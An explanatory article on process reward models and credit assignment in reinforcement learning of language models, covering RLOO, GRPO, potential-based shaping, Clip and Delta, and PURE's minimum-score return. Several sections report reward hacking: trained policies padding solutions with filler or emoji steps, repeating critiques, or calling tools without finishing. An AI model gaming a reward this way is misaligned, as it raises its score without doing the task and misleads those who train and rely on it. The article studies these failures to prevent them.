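# Fixing credit assignment for process rewards in reinforcement learning of language models

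## What are process rewards, and what is the credit-assignment problem?

A process reward is a score for one step of a language model's reasoning, usually a line or paragraph of a written solution. Developers who use reinforcement learning to train reasoning often reward only the final answer: 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. They add process rewards in the hope that the model will learn faster and learn which of its steps went wrong. But models have often learned to get high step scores while reasoning worse. In 2024 and 2025, researchers proposed several remedies, including changing how step scores add up, deriving them from a model trained only on final answers, and retraining the scoring model as training continues. Later experiments have tested whether process rewards with these remedies consistently work better than rewarding only the final answer.

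### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

Take a small problem. A group buys five tickets at 12 euros each and gets 10 per cent off the total. How much does it pay? A right solution has three steps:

1. Five tickets cost 5 × 12 = 60 euros.
2. The discount is 10 per cent of 60, which is 6 euros.
3. The group pays 60 − 6 = 54 euros.

A wrong solution might start with the same first line, continue with "the discount is 10 euros", and then correctly subtract that amount to get 50.

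The model being trained is called the policy. It receives a prompt, here the ticket problem, and writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token, which is appended to form the new state. The return of an action is the sum of all rewards from that point on. Reinforcement learning can discount later rewards by a factor γ, but nearly all language-model training sets γ to 1. With γ at 1 and a single reward at the end, every token in a response has that reward as its return.

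A verifiable reward is one that a rule can compute, such as "1 if the final answer is 54". Outcome-only training is reinforcement learning in which the only reward is the verifiable reward for the final answer.

The policy samples some responses, the rule scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters θ along the policy gradient. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives it in this form:

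$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here J is the expected return and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy gives to token a_t in state s_t. Moving the parameters along the gradient of this probability's logarithm makes the token more likely. The advantage A_t sets how far to move, and a negative advantage reverses the direction, which makes the token less likely.

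The advantage is the return minus a baseline, which is an estimate of the return the policy would have received anyway. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, a right answer to a trivial problem would get the same weight in the gradient as a right answer to a very hard one, and a wrong answer would get none. A baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can make the gradient estimate much less noisy.

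A cheap baseline comes from sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing them. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied one such method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), to language models. The baseline for response i is the average reward of the other K − 1 responses:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Suppose the policy writes four responses to the ticket problem, two right and two wrong. For a right response, the other three have rewards 1, 0 and 0, so the baseline is 1/3 and the advantage is +2/3. For a wrong response, the others have 1, 1 and 0, so the baseline is 2/3 and the advantage is −2/3. If all four were right or all four were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the problem.

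Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, also compares responses within a group. It subtracts the mean reward of the whole group from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. In the example, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The division gives extra weight to problems where nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong.

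In their usual form, both methods produce one number per response and apply it to every token. In a wrong response to the ticket problem, the correct line "5 × 12 = 60" and the mistaken discount both get −2/3 under RLOO.

### Why this is a credit-assignment problem

Credit assignment means working out which actions caused an outcome. The wrong solution contains one mistake, but outcome-only training penalises all three lines for it.

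The example also shows why training with equal credit works at all. If all four responses open with the same first line, that line gets +2/3 twice and −2/3 twice, which cancel out. The second line differs between responses, so training makes the correct discount more likely and the wrong one less likely. Comparing responses locates the error without anyone scoring individual steps, so equal credit is right on average, though noisy.

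The noise matters more as responses get longer, because long solutions soon diverge and share few lines whose credit and blame could cancel out. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives typical response lengths of about 500 tokens for easy school maths and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. If an agent makes one wrong tool call on turn 3 and fails, dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty as the mistake.

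Process rewards have to improve on coarse credit, which some evidence suggests already works fairly well. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that a response should be treated as a single action when only complete responses earn a reward. They compared REINFORCE, the simple policy-gradient method underlying RLOO, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate the expected return at every token. REINFORCE's win rate was 3.2 to 20.3 per cent higher. Those experiments used human preferences over summaries and chat replies, which are much shorter than a competition proof, so the result may not hold for long reasoning. Zhang calls equal credit "a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories".

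### What a step score means

An outcome reward model (ORM) is a learned model that scores a whole response, while a process reward model (PRM) is one that scores each step, given the prompt and the steps before it. On the wrong ticket solution, a good PRM might give the first line 0.95 and the second 0.05.

When used as a training signal, step scores can penalize a wrong step without penalizing the correct steps before it. They can also speed up learning, most obviously on hard problems. When all sampled responses fail, outcome-only training gives them all the same reward, but step scores can still separate a response that failed at the last line from one that failed at the first. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes early work that rewarded each step so that the policy could learn while right answers were still rare.

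But a score of 0.9 on a step can mean two different things. It can mean "this step is correct", or it can mean "success is likely from here". Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve the name PRM for a model that judges the correctness of the current step, and call a model that predicts future success a value model. The two come apart easily:

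- "60 is divisible by 12" is a correct step in the ticket problem, but it brings the solution no closer.
- "60 − 10 = 50" is correct arithmetic, but by then the solution has almost no chance of success.
- "The discount is 10 euros" is wrong, but a policy that habitually checks its work may still recover and answer 54.

Human annotation is expensive, so many groups label steps by Monte Carlo estimation, which mixes the two meanings. A language model continues the solution K times from a given step, and the label depends on how many continuations reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives both common versions: the soft label is the fraction of continuations that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds. If three of eight continuations from the step with the wrong discount reach the right answer, that step gets a soft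 label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1, the same hard label as a flawless step.

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained one PRM on 860,000 samples with Monte Carlo labels and another on 264,000 samples with human labels. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, the human-labelled model had an average F1 score of 56.5 and the Monte Carlo model 40.1. The Monte Carlo model was slightly better at picking the best of eight finished answers, with 65.9 per cent accuracy against 64.9. A PRM can therefore be useful for choosing answers and still be poor at finding where a solution went wrong, which is what credit assignment requires.

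### Choosing answers and training on scores

That second test uses best-of-N selection. The policy writes N complete answers, the scorer ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. A PRM gives several scores per answer, so they have to be combined into one. Zhang and colleagues multiplied them. Another common choice is to take the lowest step score, on the reasoning that one bad step ruins a solution.

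The same scorer can instead supply rewards during reinforcement learning, where its mistakes can do much more harm. In best-of-N, the policy never changes, so a mistake matters only if one of the N answers happens to trigger it, though this is more likely when N is very large. In training, every update raises the probability of whatever scored well. If the scorer overrates a certain kind of sentence, the policy writes more of them, and later updates reinforce the pattern because the scorer overrates those too. Good best-of-N results are therefore weak evidence that a PRM will be a good training reward.

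This outcome, in which the policy raises its measured reward without doing the intended task any better, is called reward hacking. Yang and colleagues recount a well-known case from a boat-racing game, in which the agent earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning. It learned to circle a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. They add that every extra reward gives the policy something more to exploit. A check of the final answer is hard to cheat because it rewards so few things, and adding process rewards weakens that protection.

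### Extra rewards that leave the goal unchanged

Researchers encountered this difficulty in reinforcement learning long before language models. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked which extra rewards one can add without changing which policy is best. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on that paper quote a failure from 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

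The cure is to pay for changes in a state's score. Let Φ(s), the potential, be any number attached to a state. Potential-based shaping adds to the reward, on each move from state s to state s′, the term

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Riding towards the goal now earns what riding away costs. Over an episode of N moves the intermediate potentials cancel in pairs, so the sum telescopes:

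$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The final potential Φ(s_N) can change which policy is best because the policy's actions determine where the episode ends, whereas the starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample in which one exit gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10, while another gives no reward and has potential 1,000. Without discounting, the shaped rewards are 110 and 1,000, so the agent learns to prefer the exit with no reward. Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. Without discounting, any constant works if it is the same for every ending. With discounting and episodes of varying length, a non-zero constant can still favour shorter or longer episodes.

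For a language model, the natural potential is the chance of reaching the right answer from the current state, which is the second meaning of a step score. Suppose that chance is 0.5 at the prompt and still 0.5 after the first line, 0.9 after the correct discount and 0.1 after the wrong one. Setting the potential to zero at the end and adding the verifiable reward gives:

| Total reward for each step (γ = 1) | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
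|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right solution | 0 | +0.4 | 1 − 0.9 = +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Wrong solution | 0 | −0.4 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | −0.5 |

The gap between the two solutions is still exactly 1, as it was under the verifiable reward alone, but most of the penalty now falls on the line with the mistake. If training credits each step with its own entry in the table, it gets the localised signal that process rewards are meant to provide, though any error in the estimated chances directly affects the update. If training credits each step with its full return, the potential acts only as a baseline, because the return from any step is the final reward minus the chance of success just before that step. The first line of the wrong solution then gets −0.5 again, and the only benefit is less noise.

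The theorem concerns which policy is best, and Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that it does not determine how a learner behaves during training. Common training methods also do not strictly meet its conditions. *TACO* (2026), which trains tool-using models with a potential difference of this kind, uses the theorem only as a soundness argument, because GRPO rescales rewards across the group and the potential is an estimate.

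Most early uses of PRMs in training lacked even this protection. They used the step scores directly as rewards, and GRPO's version for process rewards credits each step with a sum of normalised step scores. The terms in this sum don't cancel, so the total can change with the number of steps and how the policy divides its text into them.

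## Why did training on summed step rewards fail?

The simplest way to train with a PRM is to add up its step scores and have the policy maximise the total. Gao, Xu and colleagues tried this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (October 2024). Their models were small and are long out of date, but the flaw they found lies in how the rewards add up, and later groups found it with other models and tasks.

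They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with PPO and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Leaving aside a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, the total reward for a solution of K steps was

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k + 5 \cdot \text{Correct}$$

r_k is the PRM's score for step k, between 0 and 1, and Correct is the verifiable reward for the final answer. The PRM was trained on hard Monte Carlo labels, for which a larger model generated eight continuations from each step.

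Before training, the model solved 24.90 per cent of the test problems under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Training on the verifiable reward alone, which Gao and colleagues call the success reward, raised this to 30.58 per cent. Training on both the success reward and the step scores lowered accuracy to 11.16 per cent after one pass through the training data, less than half the starting figure, and accuracy fell further in later passes.

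A learned scorer does not always cause this damage. When Gao and colleagues added an ORM's score to the success reward, accuracy was 30.57 per cent, the same as without it. They suggest that an estimate of correctness adds nothing when the true answer is available. But an ORM also gives only one reward per response, so a policy cannot collect it repeatedly.

With the PRM, responses grew longer and had more steps. One trained policy, asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve" as separate steps. The PRM scored them from 0.98 down to 0.93. Later in the response, the policy wrote steps consisting of a single word or an emoji, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total return was 146.42. Each step can score at most 1 and a correct answer adds only 5, so the response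 must have had more than 140 steps.

### Why filler paid

A correct solution with four steps, each scored 0.9, earns 4 × 0.9 + 5 = 8.6. A wrong solution with forty filler steps, each scored 0.3, earns 40 × 0.3 = 12. Twenty-nine filler steps would be enough to beat the correct solution.

The policy could earn even more, 20.6, by answering correctly and then adding the filler, so the reward never favours a wrong answer in itself. But the success reward is fixed at 5 while the filler total keeps growing. In a return of 146.42, a right answer would account for about 3 per cent, so most of what the policy can gain by then comes from writing more steps.

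Two faults contributed. First, the PRM gave nearly full marks to steps with no content, which its training labels make hard to avoid. "Understand pattern" contains no mistake and barely changes the chance of success, so at least one of eight continuations will often still reach the right answer, and the step gets a label of 1. Second, the reward was a sum of step scores, so any positive score increased it. The PRM gave the one-word steps low scores, but even 0.12 is positive, so each step still added to the total. A more accurate PRM would help with the first fault, but it would remove the second only if it scored every useless step at exactly zero.

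*Cliff* (2026), a later method for learning process rewards from the first mistake in a solution, gives two conditions that together prevent this kind of hacking. A correct response must always have a higher total than an incorrect one, and an incorrect response must not be able to raise its total by lengthening the part before its first mistake. *Cliff* states these conditions for advantages, but they are also a useful test for rewards, and the plain sum of step scores fails both.

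The obvious fixes also have problems. Gao and colleagues padded a real solution in three ways: with nonsense steps at the end, with copies of a middle step, and with copies of the last sentence. They checked whether each reward scored the padded version higher than the original.

- **Dividing by the number of steps** stops the total from growing without limit. But copying a sentence that scores above the average raises the average, and with enough copies of the last sentence the padded solution beat the original.
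- **Charging a constant penalty per step** still leaves a profit on any filler step that scores more than the penalty. This reward preferred the padded solution in all three tests, given enough padding.
- **Normalising the scores**, as GRPO's version for process rewards does, only delayed the collapse in actual training. Greedy accuracy was 29.66 per cent after the second pass through the data and 12.36 per cent after the fifth.

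*ScalePRM* (2025) describes a similar problem with averages. One of its rewards weighted the average step score at 40 per cent and a verdict on the whole solution at 60 per cent. The policy learned to break simple operations into many tiny sub-steps, because easy correct steps raise the average. Under another method, which divided by the step count, the policy instead wrote its whole solution as a single step. Both policies were responding to how the solution was divided into steps, which has little to do with whether the reasoning is good.

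Other groups have since seen process reward go up while performance goes down. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), training on a standard PRM made reward rise quickly while the text grew more repetitive and accuracy fell. The sum-form runs in *Stop Summation* (2025) also collapsed. The problem also appears outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to judge responses and rewarded it when its critiques resembled human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, which raised the process reward while the outcome reward fell. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent kept calling tools to gather evidence, which its process reward encouraged, and often stopped before committing to a final result.

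### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two changes to the reward, both meant to put a ceiling on what a response can earn from its steps. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from every score and caps the result at zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

A step that scores above the threshold η now earns nothing, and a step that scores below it loses the difference. If η is 0.7, the forty filler steps that score 0.3 each lose 40 × 0.4 = 16 points in total instead of earning 12, while the correct four-step solution keeps its 5 points for the right answer.

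The second change, Delta, replaces each score with the difference between it and the next one. The last step gets no process reward, since the success reward already covers it:

$$r_k^{\text{delta}} = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

Suppose a solution has four steps with scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7. Delta turns these into rewards of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. When the rewards are summed from each step onward, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving returns of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0. Each step before the last is therefore credited with only its own score.

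The two methods can also be combined by clipping the scores and then taking differences. The table compares all the options on the same four steps. It leaves out the success reward, which adds the same amount to every entry.

| Return from each step | Step 1 (score 0.9) | Step 2 (0.8) | Step 3 (0.3) | Step 4 (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Clip, η = 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
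| Delta | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Clip, then Delta | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

Under the plain sum, the weak third step has a higher return than the fourth because more steps come after it. PPO's baseline can correct for some of this, but only to the extent that it estimates the remaining rewards accurately. Clip removes the incentive to add filler but doesn't fix credit assignment. The first two steps are fine, yet each still loses 0.4 for the mistake in the third. Only the combination puts the whole penalty on the third step.

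Clip also fails the first of *Cliff*'s conditions. A long correct solution with many steps below the threshold can lose more than the 5 points it gets for its answer, so it can earn less than a short wrong solution with no low scores. Delta passes both conditions when judged by a response's total reward, which is the first step's score plus the success reward. Regardless of length, a wrong response earns at most 1 and a correct one earns at least 5.

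The step-by-step credit still gives the model some incentive to delay the end of a solution. Each step before the last gets its own score plus the success reward, while the last step gets only the success reward, so delaying the end is worth up to one point. This incentive is much weaker than before because a step gets no credit for the filler that follows it. Delta resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee, because Delta rewards a fall in the score where shaping rewards a rise, and each step's own score stays in its return.

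Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, list Clip and Delta among the remedies for length bias. That is a fair description of their scope, since both methods limit how much a policy can gain from steps that the PRM overrates but don't help the PRM distinguish empty steps from useful ones. *Cliff* makes the same point about its own reward, noting that distinguishing padding from real progress in a longer solution depends on the judge's verdict, not on the shape of the advantage.

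### How much the bounded rewards gained

Both changes prevented the collapse. On Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, training with only the success reward and no PRM reached 30.58 per cent greedy accuracy. Clip alone reached 30.30 per cent and Delta alone reached 30.68. Together they reached 31.44 per cent, 0.86 points above training without a PRM.

The gain was slightly larger when the model sampled its answers at random from its probabilities, which is closer to how it behaves during training. Accuracy with sampling was 27.05 per cent with the success reward and 28.20 per cent with Clip and Delta added. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five more models, including three with 7 billion parameters.

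| MATH accuracy, per cent | Greedy, success reward only | Greedy, with Clip and Delta | Sampling, success reward only | Sampling, with Clip and Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 30.58 | 31.44 | 27.05 | 28.20 |
| Qwen2-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 70.26 | 70.94 | 66.29 | 68.13 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 76.34 | 76.78 | 74.22 | 74.63 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 60.14 | 60.54 | 56.39 | 58.17 |
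| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 76.42 | 76.00 | 73.12 | 74.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.16 | 83.38 | 79.95 | 81.22 |

The greedy results are weak evidence. The average gain is under 0.4 points, and one model got worse. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so an accuracy near 60 per cent has a standard error of about 0.7 points, which is larger than most of the gaps in the table. Gao and colleagues also report only one figure per configuration, with no spread over repeated runs. The sampling results are stronger evidence because they favour the process reward on all six models, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, and a consistent direction is harder to explain by chance.

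Ordinary training choices matter about as much as the process reward. Using only the success reward, Gao and colleagues varied how they filled a batch of 8,192 solutions. Sampling eight solutions to each of 1,024 questions gave a sampling accuracy 1.23 points higher than sampling one solution to each of 8,192 questions. On the same model, the process reward added 1.15 points, but it required training a separate PRM and sampling eight continuations from every labelled step.

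The paper mainly compares its trained models with the untrained ones, which makes the gains look bigger. For example, sampling accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct rose from 52.76 to 81.22 per cent, but training with the success reward alone raised it to 79.95. The untrained model tended to produce strange characters when sampled, and either kind of training largely fixed that.

Gao and colleagues also measured Pass@16, the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts is right, as a rough upper bound on what a model can do. The process reward changed this score by only −0.18 to +0.44 points. This suggests that it made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes, but did little to help them solve new ones. According to the paper's text, the improvement was consistent on every measure except one greedy score, but its tables also show slight drops for Qwen2-7B-Instruct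 in Pass@16 on MATH and in greedy accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

### DeepSeek's judgement on process rewards

Three months after these experiments, DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on training the reasoning model of that name. The rewards for reasoning came only from rules that checked the final answer and the format of the response. R1-Zero, an early version trained this way, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition. Since outcome rewards worked this well, a PRM had to add a lot to be worth the extra effort.

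DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. That passage was in the original January 2025 report, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) confirms in its reconstruction of the project, and the expanded version keeps it in a supplement. DeepSeek gave three reasons:

1. It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
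3. A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the whole pipeline.

DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search. It judged the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the added computation, but noted that its failure did not prove the approach unworkable. The passage describes no experiment and gives no figures, so it is an experienced developer's opinion that can't be checked the way Gao and colleagues' results can. "Inevitably" is also too strong as a general claim, because the runs with Clip and Delta stayed stable, although they used only small models and, in the main test, made only five passes through the data.

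The third objection applied to all learned reward models, not just those that score steps. DeepSeek avoided them for reasoning tasks. It did use them to reward helpfulness in general conversation, but only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

Later DeepSeek work partly changed this position. A rule can check a final number but not a proof, and bad reasoning can still produce the right number. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier to read a whole proof, list its faults and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. That score became the main reward for the model writing the proofs. The verifier could give a flawed proof the right score but invent the faults, so they trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real. As the proof-writing model improved, they retrained the verifier on new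 proofs that were hard to judge. By the last two rounds, automatic labelling had replaced human experts. With heavy computation at test time, the resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

So within ten months DeepSeek had accepted having to retrain a learned reward, at least for a task where a rule-based reward wouldn't work, but it had not returned to step scores. The verifier looks for faults throughout the proof, and the reward is a single number for the whole proof. This avoids having to define a step but doesn't solve the credit-assignment problem.

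DeepSeek's general-purpose models kept the same division. According to a summary by the blogger syhya (2025), DeepSeek-V3.2 used rule-based outcome rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, plus a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. According to the technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, an experimental variant called V3.2-Speciale added the reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2 for proofs. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rules and test cases supply the reward for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the policy network also judges responses against written criteria, and DeepSeek trains this judging with reinforcement learning too. The reward design that *DeepSeek-V4* describes does not include step-level scores.

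## How does taking the minimum change the credit each step gets?

Clip and Delta limit the total reward a solution can get from summed step scores. PURE (Process sUpervised Reinforcement lEarning), which its developers released in February 2025, replaces the sum with the solution's lowest step score. *Stop Summation*, their paper on the method, starts from a mismatch in how developers use the same PRM. To pick the best of several finished answers, they usually judge each one by its worst step. In training, however, the algorithm adds the step scores up. A solution with nine excellent steps and one fatal mistake therefore ranks low in selection but gets a high return in training.

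*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which proposes a way to train PRMs from final-answer labels, justifies using the worst step's score on the grounds that a chain of reasoning is correct if and only if every step is correct. That holds for a finished proof, but not for a response in which the policy catches its own mistake. If the policy writes "the discount is 10 euros", notices the error and goes on to answer 54, the mistaken step still gets the lowest score, even though the policy has corrected it.

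Evidence from answer selection also supports the minimum less strongly than the principle suggests. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) tested four ways to combine step scores and found that the mean did slightly better than the minimum. It kept the minimum anyway, because one error invalidates a proof.

On their project blog, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain why PURE takes the minimum score instead of multiplying the scores, which would also punish a single bad step. PURE's scores can be negative, and two negative scores multiply to a positive one. A product also shrinks towards zero as steps accumulate. For example, fifty steps that each score 0.9 have a product of about 0.005.

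### The return and how PURE computes it

According to the model card for PURE's reward model, the score of a step is the probability that it is right minus the probability that it is wrong. Scores therefore run from −1 to 1, and a step above zero counts as correct. The objective is to maximise the expected lowest score in a solution of n steps:

$$\max_\theta \ \mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_1, \dots, r_n)\big]$$

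Let w be the position of the worst step. The steps before w led the policy to it, so they share its score. The steps after w cannot change the minimum, so they get nothing. The return from step t is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

To avoid changing the code that adds up rewards, PURE changes the rewards that go into it:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(-r_j/T)} \cdot r_i$$

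The fraction is a weight, and the weights in a solution add up to 1. Lower scores get higher weights, and the temperature T controls how much higher. As T approaches zero, the worst step's weight approaches 1 and all the others approach 0. The new rewards from step t onward then sum to the worst score if the worst step is at step t or later, and to zero if it came earlier.

The table shows the results for a solution whose third step is wrong.

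| Return from each step | Step 1 (score 0.9) | Step 2 (0.8) | Step 3 (−0.5) | Step 4 (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Exact minimum | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Reweighted, T = 0.1 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Reweighted, T = 1 | 0.08 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.12 |

Under the plain sum, the wrong step has a positive return because the reward for the good step after it outweighs its own negative reward. Without a baseline, training would make the mistake more likely. Taking the minimum makes that return negative. At T = 1, the approximation is poor, and the solution as a whole still earns a small positive return. The main experiments used T = 0.1, which matches the exact rule to two decimals in this example.

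The match is this good only because one score is far below the rest. At T = 0.1, a step that scores 0.1 lower than another gets about 2.7 times as much weight, so steps with similar scores share the weight. If all four steps score 0.9, the weights are equal at any temperature and the returns are 0.9, 0.675, 0.45 and 0.225, so later steps get less credit even though they are equally good.

*Stop Summation* compared three temperatures on Qwen2.5-7B. The average over five maths benchmarks was 45.6 per cent at T = 0.1 and 42.8 per cent at both 0.01 and 1, so moving closer to the exact minimum by lowering T from 0.1 to 0.01 did not help. The comparison is shaky, though, because it is supposed to cover training with some verifiable rewards, but the five scores for T = 0.1 are identical to those in the paper's main results for training on process rewards alone.

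### Bounded returns and shared blame

*Stop Summation* claims two benefits for the minimum. One is that the return stays within the range of a single score, however many steps the policy writes. Forty filler steps that each score 0.3 have a sum of 12 but a minimum of 0.3. Adding a step to a solution can never raise the minimum, so the policy can't increase its return by padding.

In *Hindsight Memory-PRM*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove some properties of a closely related rule, which they use to train an agent that manages its own memory. They credit each step with the lowest score from that step onward, whereas PURE gives zero credit to steps after the worst one. They show that inflating one score adds no credit unless that score is the lowest from some step onward. A policy therefore cannot make up for a bad step by raising the score of a good one. PURE's exact rule has this property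 too.

The other claimed benefit is that blame goes to the steps that led to the error. *Stop Summation* illustrates this with a nine-step response from training. Three steps plan the work and six carry it out, and the PRM scored four of those six below zero. Under the plain sum, the planning steps have returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps have negative returns, so the policy learns to plan but not to solve. With the reweighted scores, all nine returns are negative, and the largest penalty, −0.32, falls on the first wrong step.

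That last detail comes from the temperature, which *Stop Summation* set to 1 for this illustration. The seventh step has the worst score, −0.70, and the fifth is the first wrong step. At T = 0.1, the same scores give returns of about −0.66 for each of the first five steps, −0.58 for each of the next two and almost zero for the last two. The four correct steps at the start are then penalized as much as the first wrong step.

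Taking the minimum spares the steps after the worst one, but it penalises every step before it, much as outcome-only training does. If the three lines of the wrong ticket solution score 0.9, −0.9 and −0.6, their returns are −0.9, −0.9 and 0. Training still has to compare this response with others to learn that the correct line, "5 × 12 = 60", is not at fault. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) start from the opposite concern, that training fails to credit the correct intermediate steps of partly successful solutions.

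### When every step is right

Giving zero credit to the steps after the lowest-scoring one is lenient if that step is a mistake, but harsh if the solution has no mistakes. Suppose the four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, all positive and therefore all rated correct. The exact returns are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, so the weak third step gets more credit than the better step after it.

The fourth and last step would get a higher return if it were slightly worse than the third step instead of clearly better. With a score of 0.29, it would be the worst step, and its return would be 0.29.

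This happens because a step's score affects the weights on earlier steps, but its return counts only the rewards from that step onward. A good fourth step leaves the third step's 0.3 in place but gets no credit for doing so. Ordinary returns rely on the assumption that an action cannot change earlier rewards, but the reweighting breaks this assumption. The first step's return is still the true minimum, but later steps can get credit that works against the stated objective.

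An exact method exists. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, show how to maximise an expected minimum with standard algorithms. The first step earns its own score. Each later step earns

$$\min(0,\ r_t - h_t)$$

where h_t is the lowest score so far. A step that sets a new low pays for the drop, and any other step earns zero. For the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.9, −0.1, −0.5 and 0, which add up to the minimum, 0.3. The last step again gets zero, but zero is now the best result any step after the first can have. PURE gives the same zero to steps after the worst one while paying positive credit to the steps before it.

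The exact method needs a policy that takes the running minimum as an input, because the best action can depend on it. Nägele and colleagues give a two-step example in which one option is a gamble that usually pays 1 but sometimes pays −2. The gamble is worth taking after a first reward of 1, but after a first reward of −1 it cannot raise the minimum and might lower it, so the other option is better. A language model's input includes everything it has written but not the PRM's scores, so it would have to infer the running minimum from the text.

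### How much one wrong score matters

If the PRM wrongly gives −0.5 to one step of a correct ten-step solution, and every step would otherwise score 0.8, the sum falls from 8.0 to 6.7 and the minimum falls from 0.8 to −0.5. Both drop by 1.3, but only the minimum becomes negative, so the policy learns to avoid a correct solution even though the other nine steps scored well.

False alarms affect long solutions most. If a PRM wrongly flags 2 per cent of correct steps, independently of one another, a correct ten-step solution has an 18 per cent chance of containing a false alarm, and a correct fifty-step solution has a 64 per cent chance. Taking the minimum removes the reward for padding, but it therefore also gives the policy an incentive to leave out steps, including useful ones.

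Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) object to the minimum in *VeriGate* because one biased step score can distort the reward for a whole response. When they plotted a PRM's scores, many correct solutions to hard problems scored low. Their method uses the PRM only when every sampled response has failed. It goes back to adding up future step scores, then compares each total with the average over all steps in the group. This comparison cancels any shift or rescaling that applies equally to all the totals for a prompt, but not what one response gains by adding extra steps with positive scores, so the problem that the minimum solved can return.

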